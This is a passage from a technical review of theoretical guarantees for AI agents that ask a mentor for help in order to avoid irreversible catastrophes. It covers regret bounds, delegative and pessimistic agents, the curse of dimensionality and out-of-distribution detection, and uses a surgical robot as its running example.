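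The agent behaves the same way whatever the reward function is, so "high reward" here means reward close to what the surgeon's own work would earn. Suppose a hospital scores her work at 0.9 per step, and an insurer who cares mainly about cost scores it at 0.2. In a long enough run, the robot would get about 0.9 from the hospital and 0.2 from the insurer. It has learned only to act as she does and to stay in the kinds of states where she would be, not to pursue either goal.

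Plaut and colleagues describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first no-regret guarantee for multichain MDPs. The claim has to concern infinite sets of states, because a mentor makes the problem easy when there are finitely many. The agent can ask the mentor once in each state and repeat the answer whenever it returns, so it has zero regret and never asks more questions than there are states. With a million states, this might be too slow to be practical, but it is enough for sublinear regret as T grows. The method fails with infinitely many states because the agent may never return to the same one.

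### Ruin near the end of a run

An agent that avoids catastrophe also earns high reward, but an agent can earn high reward without avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the mentor stays out of Hell and earns 1 at every step, and the agent copies it perfectly until only √T steps remain, then deliberately walks into Hell. The agent still earns 1 at every step before the last √T.

| Steps in the run | Steps in Hell | Regret per step | Chance of ruin |
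|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

The agent's regret is √T, so it is a no-regret agent, although it ends every run in ruin. In one dimension, its regret grows more slowly than the T^(3/4) in Theorem 10. If the agent is a surgical robot, the patient's life continues after the run ends, but the regret includes only the remaining steps of the run.

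Low regret limits how often an agent enters Hell early. If the regret is 100 in a run of 10,000 steps, the chance of entering Hell during the first half is at most 2 percent, because each such run would lose at least 5,000 in reward. But an agent that enters Hell at the start of 1 percent of runs has the same regret of 100 as one that spends the last 100 steps of every run there.

The catastrophe bound can distinguish these agents from a safe one if the payoff is the probability that an action does not lead to Hell. The bound requires total catastrophe regret to tend to zero, and both agents violate this. The agent that ruins every run loses a full point at the fatal step, so its catastrophe regret is 1 for every T. The agent that goes to Hell in a fixed 1 percent of runs has a catastrophe regret that stays at 0.01.

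The 2026 algorithm's bound on drift limits the chance of ruin even more directly. An agent that enters Hell stays there, so its chance of being in Hell at a given step is its chance of having been ruined by then. The chance of being in any given region, including Hell, differs between the two runs by at most R, so the agent's chance of having been ruined by any step exceeds the mentor's by at most R. If R is 0.03 and the mentor has a 20 percent chance of ruin, the agent's chance is at most 23 percent.

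## What the mentor must be like, and whether the agent can surpass or do without one

An agent judged only against its mentor also learns her faults. For example, if a surgeon always removes more tissue than necessary, the robot she mentors will too. Theorems make different assumptions about the mentor, and under some of them the agent can learn to outperform her.

### What can go wrong with a mentor

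A mentor is safe if she makes no irreparable mistakes and skilled if she earns a high reward. A surgeon who operates superbly but severs an artery once in 1,000 operations is skilled but not safe. Plaut and colleagues require neither quality, so a robot she mentors may have no catastrophe regret and still sever arteries as often as she does.

The mentor does not have to recognize danger, however. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, yet fail to notice the danger when a machine begins it. In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish a mentor, who only has to behave well herself, from a supervisor, who has to understand each risky action in order to block it. They add that blocking is better if the supervisor can be trusted to spot the danger, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

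The mentor also has to be consistent. Plaut and colleagues assume that she always does the same thing in the same state. Suppose instead that in some states she clips a vessel half the time and holds still otherwise, and that either action is fine. An agent that discards every policy that contradicts one of her answers will soon have no policies left. The learner in the 2026 algorithm only lowers the weights of such policies, but in those states it will still be wrong about what she will do roughly half the time. If those states keep coming up, its errors grow in proportion to T, and the proof no longer works.

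The same happens if the mentor is consistent but her policy is not in the agent's policy class. For example, the class might contain only thresholds, and even the best threshold might differ from the surgeon's choices at 1 percent of steps. With the settings from the earlier example, a run of 10,000 steps would then have about 100 wrong proposals that no amount of learning removes, and the bound on the total loss would be 100 × 0.01 × L, or L. A run of a million steps would have 10,000 such proposals, each adding at most 0.001L to the loss, so the bound would grow to 10L, when it should shrink as runs get longer. The number of questions may also grow in proportion to T, because every wrong proposal in an unfamiliar state leads to a question.

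Finally, the mentor must answer in time. If she answers the Heaven or Hell question one step late, her answer is useless. But the 2026 algorithm uses its random queries only to train the learner, so those answers could arrive somewhat later without putting the current step at risk. In the example with 10,000 steps, about 1,000 of the 1,130 questions are random queries, which leaves at most about 130 that the surgeon must answer immediately.

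The timing of questions also matters to the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes work by Hoque and colleagues (2021), who assumed that a person would rather answer several questions in a row than be interrupted repeatedly. Their agent starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but in fewer stretches.

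### A mentor who is safe but only sometimes right

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that an agent can approach the best achievable reward even if its mentor is mediocre. In every state, the mentor must take only safe actions and must take some optimal action with a probability greater than a fixed number p. An action is safe if it does not lower the best long-run average reward still achievable. Permanently moving from a region worth 0.9 per step to one worth 0.8 is therefore unsafe, but the mentor may make any mistake that she can undo.

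For example, a surgeon might take the best action, with reward 0.9, a tenth of the time and otherwise choose safe actions with reward 0.5. She averages 0.54 per step, while the robot's average approaches 0.9. A robot that always asked her would stay at 0.54, so constant asking does not lead to low regret here, unlike in the theorem of Plaut and colleagues.

Kosoy assumes finitely many states and actions, and a known reward for each state. The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves, and the mentor meets the two conditions under every hypothesis. The agent then proceeds as follows:

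1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates, which means that the mentor chooses and carries out an action.
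4. It updates its beliefs from the new state and from the mentor's action, if there was one. It then drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, then until the next interval it takes only actions that pass the check, and it delegates to the mentor when no action passes.

The agent delegates only a limited number of times because it learns something each time. Under the hypothesis it is following, the mentor takes the action in question with probability greater than p. Under other hypotheses, whose total probability is at least η, she never takes it, so her choice helps the agent tell the hypotheses apart. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is on the order of ln(N)/(ηp).

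Without the threshold η, the agent would have to delegate whenever an action was unsafe under any hypothesis, however improbable. But using the threshold means the agent may drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most η(N − 1). For N = 10 hypotheses, p = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this probability is at most 0.9 percent, and the agent delegates on the order of 23,000 times. Raising η to 0.01 reduces the delegations to about 2,300 but raises the limit on the probability to 9 percent.

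Kosoy's bounds use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. A reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, so the agent in effect plans over 1/(1 − γ) steps. As γ tends to 1, the regret and the delegations are at most of the order of:

average regret per step: (1 − γ)^(1/4)

number of delegations: (1 − γ)^(−1/4)

The limit on delegations may fail in a share of runs that shrinks at the same rate as the average regret. Leaving out constants, a planning horizon of 10,000 steps gives an average regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million steps gives an average regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. But the constants are large, and the regret bound also contains the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. This factor is about 32 for 10 hypotheses and 1,000 for 100. Ignoring the remaining factors, the bound is informative only for horizons beyond a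 million steps with 10 hypotheses and a trillion steps with 100.

The mentor must also be safe without exception. Suppose the mentor is a surgeon who nicks an artery once in 10,000 steps. No hypothesis on the agent's list allows for an unsafe mentor, so when the agent sees the accident, it can only conclude that the action was safe. If it also comes to believe that the action is optimal, it may repeat the action at every opportunity.

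Maillard and colleagues (2019), whose agent asks for demonstrations, also assume finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues report that the agent's regret bound contains a parameter, γ*, that depends on the world, so the guarantee can be much better in one world than in another, and in the worst case it is linear in T. They also write that the regret bounds of Maillard and of Kosoy grow linearly with the number of states. However, Kosoy states the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses and how harmful recoverable mistakes are, without explicitly including the number of states.

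### Mentors for agents with very large priors

Three agents designed by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others replace Kosoy's short list with a countable one, which may be infinite. It could contain every computer program that generates a world. The state no longer matters, because a program may use the whole history of the run, so these agents need no measure of distance between states. However, computing their beliefs exactly is intractable for such large lists.

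Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a pessimistic agent. It ranks the possible worlds by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these worlds is highest. If β is 0.95 and the agent assigns four worlds probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent, it keeps the first three. Suppose going through a door is worth 0.9 in the two most probable worlds and 0.1 in the others, while staying put is worth 0.5 in all of them. An agent that maximized its expected reward would go through the door, for an average of 0.82. The pessimistic agent stays, because the door is worth only 0.1 in the third world.

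Such an agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and works out what that policy would earn in that world. If that amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. In the example, suppose the margin is uniform between 0 and 2 and the agent is sure that the mentor would go through the door. The agent then has a 90 percent chance of drawing a world in which the door is worth 0.9, and the margin has a 20 percent chance of being below 0.4, so the agent defers 18 percent of the time.

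If the prior includes the true world and the mentor's policy, the probability of deferring tends to zero, and the agent's expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be. But this comparison starts from the agent's present situation, so even an agent already in Hell would meet the standard. Cohen and Hutter also give no convergence rate for either result.

A separate theorem covers irreparable mistakes. For any event that has never happened, such as the destruction of a hospital wing, there is a conceivable twin world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before the event can distinguish the two worlds, so if β is high enough, the agent still considers the twin, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or defers to the mentor. This reverses the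 argument about jumping off roofs, where the twin world gave maximal reward, so the agent kept trying.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the twin. If that prior probability is 1 in 100,000, a bound of 1 percent requires a β of 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a program could detect it within the limits on time and memory that define the prior. But the theorem also applies to harmless and beneficial novelties, and the mentor can still cause the event herself.

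Cohen and colleagues' agent in the curiosity paper, Mentee, follows a different rule. It maximizes its expected reward and defers according to how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor. Its prior covers all computable worlds and a countable set of mentor policies. The prior must have finite entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn and the probability of deferring tends to zero. Mentee's value also becomes at least as high as the mentor's, but again only when the mentor's value is measured from Mentee's current situation.

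Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored by themselves. It deferred to the mentor at about 7 percent of steps. They point out that Mentee is safe only when it explores, and that when it acts on its own, it may still generalize badly and destroy itself.

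Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does not use rewards. It keeps the most probable models of the mentor, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose the surgeon cuts with probability 0.7 and holds still with probability 0.3 under one model, and does each with probability 0.5 under another. The robot then cuts with probability 0.5, holds still with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. With deterministic models, this becomes the familiar rule of asking whenever the remaining models disagree.

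The prior only has to contain the mentor's policy, which may be random and may depend on the history of the run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the mentor in charge throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator, while the probability that the imitator asks the mentor tends to zero. Like the regret in the 2026 theorem, this guarantee compares two separate runs, so doing well after a disaster is not enough for the imitator to satisfy it.

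In a toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations show clearly enough that the probabilities behind them are wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions, or about one for every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

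### Where the room for improvement comes from

To surpass its mentor reliably, an agent needs information about rewards, which the imitator and the 2026 algorithm do not use. If the agent is limited to actions the mentor might take, she must also vary her behavior. Kosoy's conditions require the mentor to sometimes take an optimal action, so a mentor who always does the same thing in a given state meets them only if she is already optimal. The proof by Plaut and colleagues requires this consistency, which would leave Kosoy's agent no room to improve on the mentor.

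Cohen and Hutter give an example with two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor tosses a fair coin, so she averages 0.75. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. But they also prove, under a condition on the prior, that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. If she always chose tails, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably do the same forever. Mentee has no such restriction, so it might discover heads by itself, but it might also fall into a trap.

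| Agent | Assumptions | Guarantee | Questions | Can it surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 algorithm, Plaut and colleagues | Measure of distance, local generalization, consistent mentor with a policy from a known class | Average reward approaches the mentor's over separate runs | Order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) if the states stay within bounds | Not on average in long runs |
| Delegative agent, Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses, mentor who is always safe and sometimes optimal | Average reward approaches the optimum | Order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) in most runs | Yes |
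| Pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter | Prior that contains the world and the mentor's policy | Eventually at least the mentor's value from its present situation, and probably no unprecedented events of its own making | Probability tends to zero, no rate | Yes |
| Mentee, Cohen and colleagues (2020) | The same, with finite entropy | Eventually at least the mentor's value from its present situation | Probability tends to zero, no rate | Yes |
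| Imitator, Cohen and colleagues (2021) | Prior that contains the mentor's policy | Events unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely | Probability tends to zero | No |

### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive, or may not arrive until later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act. An example is a robot that already sutures ordinary wounds well and decides for each new wound whether to suture it or leave it alone. Abstaining earns 0, while committing (using the existing skill) earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

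Each input is a list of n numbers, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. These two assumptions let the agent do without a mentor. In the Heaven or Hell problem, waiting was useless because the agent could not try anything on a small scale. Here the harm grows only gradually with distance from a place where the skill is known to work, so the agent can run experiments that do limited harm.

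Liaw and Plaut show that any guarantee of low regret must depend on how far away the inputs are. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and the chance that an input lies farther away than r is 1/r for every r above 1. The average distance is then infinite, and so is the expected loss of any agent that always commits on its first step. Caution doesn't help if every input is far away. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T, and committing either always earns 1 or earns 1 − LT. If it earns 1 − LT, a single attempt adds LT − 1 to the agent's regret. If it always earns 1, never trying gives a regret of T. The agent cannot tell which case it is in without trying, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

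Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and cuts it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It always abstains outside these cubes. Inside a cube, it commits until it is highly confident, based on the rewards there, that committing is harmful, and then abstains in that cube from then on. For one dimension and 10,000 steps, the radius is about 9.2 and the cubes are roughly 400 short intervals. The agent can be this bold within the ball because, with L = 1, no single attempt there can lose much more than 9.2 on average.

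If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of:

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input is at least ln T from the origin)

Here σ² measures the noise in the rewards. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution, but the bound can be very weak. In one dimension, ignoring constants, the first term drops below T only when T reaches tens of millions of steps. With the 1/r distribution, the agent abstains because of distance at about 11 percent of steps in a run of 10,000 and about 7 percent in a run of a million. If committing would have been right at one of those steps, the agent loses that reward and never finds out, whereas a mentor could have shown it what to do.

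The algorithm also needs to know L, σ² and T, although doubling can remove the need to know T. The assumption that abstaining is always harmless fails when a wound is bleeding heavily.

In this model the inputs do not depend on the agent's earlier actions, so nothing corresponds to Hell. An attempt that loses 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly affects the average in a run of a billion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T, and they suggest studying inescapable traps instead.

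## What the guarantee says over a finite time

The theorems describe what happens as runs get longer, but a hospital uses its robot for a limited time. Putting numbers into the bounds of Plaut and colleagues shows how long a run must be before the bounds guarantee much. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are rough because they leave out constant factors. They are also mostly upper bounds, not predictions. In the earlier example with 10,000 steps, the bound on the loss was 0.3L, while the actual loss was at most about 0.05L.

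The random queries are an exception. The agent makes them in every world, however easy, so their share of the steps is a minimum.

### From steps to years

With the settings in Theorem 6, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of variables that describe a state. For this share to reach 1 percent, T must be 100^(2n+2), or 10^(4n+4).

| Numbers per state | Steps until the agent asks 1% of the time | Duration at one decision a second | Bound on total loss for that run |
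|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^8 | 3.2 years | 0.18 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 32,000 years | 0.28 |
| 3 | 10^16 | 320 million years | 0.37 |
| 10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^36 years | 1.01 |

The last column assumes that L and d are both 1 and omits the smoothness term. A bound of 0.18 means that over three years the robot's chance of a catastrophe could be up to 18 percentage points higher than if it had always taken the surgeon's action. With L = 10, the bound would be 1.8, which is too large to rule anything out. With L = 1, the bound would take about 10^14 steps, or three million years, to fall to 0.01.

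The bound on average regret per step is essentially the same number. If the surgeon earns 0.9 per step, the theorem guarantees the robot only about 0.72 per step after three years.

Including the proof's constants raises the 0.18 to about 0.35 for a class of VC dimension 1 and uniformly distributed states. In ten dimensions, including them raises the limit on questions from 1 percent of steps to about 24 percent, even if no two visited states are more than 1 apart.

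In one dimension, the smaller ε of T^(−3/4) mentioned earlier removes most of the problem. The bound for 10^8 steps falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, while the share of steps on which the agent asks a question rises only from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

In higher dimensions there is much less to gain. Suppose the share of questions falls as T^(−s) and the loss as T^(−r), ignoring logarithms. The best settings that Theorem 5 allows then satisfy

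n × r + (n + 1) × s = 1

The loss shrinks only if s is below 1/(n+1). With ten numbers per state (n = 10), it therefore takes more than 10^22 steps to bring the rate of asking down to 1 percent, even if the designer accepts that the loss hardly shrinks.

### Why each extra number costs so much

To have an answer within about 0.01 of every state, an agent needs on the order of 100 answers on a line, 10,000 in a square and 10^20 in ten dimensions. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

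An agent in ten dimensions needs a larger ε. For 10^8 steps, Theorem 6 sets ε to about 0.19, so the agent can lose up to 0.19L from a single wrong proposal. To compensate, it has to make fewer wrong proposals, which requires more random queries. It makes random queries on 43 percent of its steps, compared with 1 percent in one dimension. After three years of operations, the surgeon would still be answering a query almost every other second.

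The same exponent appears in a problem without mentors or traps. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the best achievable average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Their algorithm divides each dimension into m equal parts and treats all states in the same cell alike. Its regret has two main parts:

- an error from treating different states alike, which grows as T/m
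- the cost of learning about every cell, which grows as m^n × √T

Choosing m to balance them gives regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. In one dimension, over 10^8 steps, this gives 100 intervals and a regret of about a million.

This match doesn't show that the exponent is unavoidable. The lower bound that Ortner and Ryabko prove grows only as √T, or 10,000 in the same example, which leaves a large gap. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) cites a later paper by Lakshmanan, Ortner and Ryabko with improved upper bounds. For agents with a mentor, the impossibility theorems of Plaut and colleagues cover mentors of unlimited complexity and worlds without local generalization. They don't show how many questions the agent must ask when the policy class is simple and local generalization holds.

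### Three ways to need fewer questions

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of data before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. Recordings of past operations could train the learner and fill the list of familiar states. But a billion recorded states, spread evenly, would be about 0.00003 apart in two dimensions and 0.13 apart in ten. Real recordings are also uneven: they are densest where surgeons usually work and sparse in the rare situations where the robot most needs an answer.

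Another reply is that ten sensor readings may not mean ten dimensions. If two numbers, such as the depth and angle of the blade, determine all ten readings, the visited states lie on a two-dimensional surface, and only points on that surface count in the packing argument. A designer who knew this could set k and ε for two dimensions, and the share of random queries in a run of 10^8 steps would fall from 43 percent to about 5 percent.

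If the designer is wrong about this, the bound on the loss in Theorem 5 still holds, because it does not depend on n. But ε would be about 0.002, and in ten dimensions almost every state would be unfamiliar at that distance, so the robot would ask nearly all the time. Sensor noise can have a similar effect, because independent noise in ten readings spreads the states over all ten dimensions once ε is smaller than the noise.

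A simpler policy class can help even more, but these bounds don't reflect that, because d only multiplies the result and leaves the exponent unchanged. The 2026 algorithm asks in an unfamiliar state even when every policy that fits the mentor's answers prescribes the same action there. If an agent asks only when the remaining policies disagree, the limit on questions for a finite class is the same in any number of dimensions. With thresholds and random states, such an agent asks fewer than 30 questions in a million steps, while the 2026 algorithm makes about 31,600 random queries. The large numbers in the table therefore come from the 2026 algorithm and its proof, and easier problems may need far less help.

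### What "unbounded" covers

As Plaut and colleagues write, their algorithm can handle an unbounded space of inputs because the number of queries scales with the largest distance between observed inputs. However, the bound stays sublinear only if the term (diameter/ε)^n in Theorem 5 does. With the ε of Theorem 6, this requires the expected value of diameter^n to grow more slowly than T^(1/(n+1)).

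Independent draws from a bell curve easily meet this condition. Although the curve has no end, 10^8 draws cover a range of only about 11 standard deviations. A random walk does not meet it. Suppose the state is a single number that changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After T steps, the walk covers a range of about 1.6 × √T. Since ε is 1/√T, the term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on questions is no longer sublinear.

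This is not just a loose bound. After 10^8 steps, the walk has covered a range of about 16,000, and ε is 0.0001. Each stretch of length ε therefore contains only about 0.6 visited states on average. A large share of new states would have no close neighbour, and the agent would have to ask about them.

A designer who expects such a walk can choose a larger ε. With ε = T^(−1/3) and k = T^(5/6), the number of questions grows as T^(5/6) and the loss shrinks as T^(−1/6), ignoring logarithms. This works in one dimension if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension. The theorem's smoothness condition would not be enough, because the baseline distribution would have to cover every place the walk could reach, so σ would shrink at least as fast as 1/T.

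In two dimensions, the same kind of walk has a squared diameter that grows in proportion to T. Dividing it by ε² makes it even larger, so no ε that shrinks with T gives a sublinear bound. Even in one dimension, the bound is not sublinear if the state is the number of seconds since the robot was switched on, because the diameter is then T and every moment is eventually far from all earlier ones. "Unbounded" therefore means that the designer need not fix the limits of the world in advance, not that the agent can keep travelling into new territory and still ask for help less and less often.

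### The length of the run has to be known

As explained earlier, doubling cannot make the total loss tend to zero, although Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know T. The same problem affects every agent that does not know T, because any expected loss from its first steps stays in the total. With an optimal mentor, the total can therefore tend to zero only if the expected loss is zero at every point in the run. This is an inference from their definitions, not one of their theorems.

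An agent can meet this requirement for a finite policy class by asking whenever the remaining policies disagree, but the same rule may make it ask forever for a class such as intervals.

The guarantee of high reward has the same weakness. Suppose the mentor goes to Heaven, and an agent that doesn't know T has a 1 percent chance of entering Hell in its first 1,000 steps. After 10^8 steps, its regret is about a million. Its regret per step stays near 1 percent or higher however long it runs, so it is not a no-regret agent. Theorem 10 therefore also needs a known horizon, unless the agent never makes an irreversible mistake that its mentor would avoid.

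Plaut and colleagues cite *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) for doubling. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options. Besson and Kaufmann prove that doubling preserves a regret bound that grows as T^γ, for any γ between 0 and 1, up to a constant factor of about 3.4 for √T and 2.5 for T^(3/4). Doubling does not preserve bounds that grow as log T, because it can turn them into (log T)². Their theorem does not cover bounds that shrink as T grows.

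Their proof adds up the regret from each stretch. This works for a bandit because the gambler faces the same machines in every stretch. In a world with traps, restarting the algorithm does not reset the world, so an agent that enters Hell in one stretch starts the next one there. Ortner and Ryabko can use doubling for an MDP because they assume every starting state allows the same average reward.

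Doubling can still keep the total loss over an unlimited lifetime below a fixed limit, which may be more useful to a hospital. It does not require knowing in advance when the robot will retire. In one dimension, with L = d = 1 and the smaller ε of T^(−3/4), a first stretch of about 44 million steps keeps the total below 0.01 forever, ignoring constants. At one decision a second, that stretch lasts 1.4 years, and the agent asks at about 2.5 percent of its steps.

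### The cost of computing a proposal

Longer runs improve the guarantee but make the general algorithm slower. Over T steps, with a VC dimension of d, its learner keeps a list of up to (41T)^d policies, and at every step it checks what each one would do. For 10^8 steps and a VC dimension of 1, the list can contain 4.1 billion policies. A computer that checks a billion policies a second would then need about four seconds per step, which is too slow for a robot that acts once a second. With a VC dimension of 2, each step would take more than 500 years.

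Some classes, such as thresholds, don't need this list. For others, Plaut and colleagues hope to use methods that replace the list with a few calls per step to an optimization program. These methods would also have to keep errors rare enough for the safety proof to hold.

### The first thousand steps

None of the main theorems gives the probability of catastrophe in the first thousand steps, which a surgeon would need when deciding whether to let the robot start on Monday. Theorem 6 bounds an average over many possible runs, up to an unstated constant, and the bound applies to the whole run.

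The proof gives a way to calculate a bound over a finite time. At every step, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most L × ε lower than if it took the mentor's action. Over 1,000 steps, the total loss is at most 1,000 × L × ε, which is 0.1L when ε = 0.0001 and 0.001L when ε = 0.000001. The calculation has no hidden constants and does not depend on the learner, the policy class or smoothness.

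The actual risk early in a run may be much lower, because the agent's list starts out empty. If the states are uniform between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.0001, the agent asks at more than 900 of its first 1,000 steps. It acts alone fewer than 100 times, so its expected loss is below 0.01L. In this example, the robot's risk is lowest at the start, when the surgeon makes nearly all the decisions.

A safety claim based on this requires an upper limit on L, even though the agent can run without one. It also has to count the surgeon's own risk, because the bound covers only what the robot adds. If each of her actions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 1 percent over 1,000 steps and 63 percent over 100,000. Across 1,000 robots, an added risk of 0.001 per robot allows an average of one additional catastrophe.

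A usable claim might be that, over 1,000 steps, the robot adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of severing an artery if L is at most 1 and the surgeon answers every question in time. The claim would also have to include how the robot measures distance, what risk the surgeon herself poses, and how many questions she should expect.

The value of L would be the hardest part to support. It limits the harm from taking the wrong action just beyond the point where the surgeon switches to another action. Testing it directly at a distance of a millionth from the switch would require taking that wrong action millions of times and counting the catastrophes. Tests farther away need fewer trials, but they could miss a sudden jump in risk right beside the switch.

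## Whether agents can tell when to ask

In the proofs, the agent measures exactly how far its state is from the states on its list, so it never mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues write that the agent must identify unfamiliar situations accurately to avoid asking too often. A real robot would have to estimate unfamiliarity from camera images or its neural network's outputs. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and real detectors make mistakes.

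### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection lets the agent act alone in an unfamiliar state. This does no harm if its proposed action is right, but a wrong action can lose more than L × ε, the most it could lose in a familiar state. A false alarm makes the agent ask in a familiar state. This adds no risk, because the agent then takes the mentor's action, but it uses up a question.

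The table uses the earlier example, in which the surgeon holds still below 0.5 and cuts at 0.5 or above, with L = 1. It compares an exact measure of distance with two faulty detectors whose errors occur at random.

| Detector | Maximum loss, 10,000 steps | Maximum loss, 1 million steps | Steps with a question, 10,000 steps | Steps with a question, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 0.3 | 0.15 | 11% | 3.3% |
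| Misses 1 in 100 unfamiliar states | 0.3 | 0.75 | 11% | 3.3% |
| False alarm in 1 in 20 familiar states | 0.3 | 0.15 | 16% | 8.1% |

The loss from a missed detection is at most 0.5, because every state is within 0.5 of one where the surgeon would take the proposed action. The detector misses only 1 unfamiliar state in 100, so the average loss from a wrong proposal in an unfamiliar state is at most 0.005. In the shorter run this is less than the 0.01 that a wrong proposal can lose in a familiar state, so the bound stays at 0.3. In the longer run ε is only 0.001, so the limit for unfamiliar states is the larger one, and 150 wrong proposals at up to 0.005 each give a bound of 0.75.

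The number of wrong proposals keeps growing with the length of the run, so a detector with a fixed miss rate, however low, breaks the proof that the total loss tends to zero. With a fixed rate of false alarms, the safety bound still holds, but the agent can't become self-sufficient. If the detector raises false alarms in 1 of 20 familiar states, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question never falls below 5 percent.

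Most detectors produce a score, and the agent asks when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured a similar trade-off for programs that check an AI agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) before they run. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the full set of checks caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of valid ones. Two of the checks caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from a third check, which compares the command's options with the tool's help text.

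Suppose 1 command in 100 is invalid. An agent that asked at every flag would then ask roughly 1,086 questions in 10,000 commands, and 990 of them would be about valid commands. It would also run about four invalid commands without asking. These checks test only whether a command is valid, and a valid command can still delete the wrong folder.

The table is also based on the assumption that the detector's misses are unrelated to the agent's wrong proposals. If the detector relies on the same neural network that proposes the actions, something that network has not learned can cause both errors. The average miss rate could then be low even though the detector fails in the states where the agent is about to do harm.

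### States that look the same

Even a perfect detector fails if the agent cannot observe what distinguishes two states. Suppose two customers of a shop have the same name, and the shop's software shows an agent only one of them. The agent sees the same thing whether or not the second customer exists, so the measured distance between the two situations is zero, and no choice of ε makes the agent ask in one but not the other. If the right action differs between the two situations, local generalization fails for every L.

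*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studies cases like this, in which an agent is about to make an irreversible change to a record. The paper concludes that the sign of a second record has to come from the software. Even that may not be enough, since most of the earlier agents in the study went ahead when the software reported only the number of matching records, though that number included a second record.

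The most effective remedy in the study was to have the software withhold all matching customer records until a detail from the user, such as a street, matched one of them. This did not depend on the agent's judgement. Asking the user helps only if the answer distinguishes the records, but when the user was truthful and knew the street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one customer.

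### Learning to recognize a dead end

Some detectors learn from examples of what went wrong. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots that could get stuck, such as by pushing an object off a table. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot recover from it by itself, even though a person can still reset it. A neural network classifier, trained on labelled examples, estimates the probability that the robot's state is reversible, and the robot asks for a reset when that probability is below one half.

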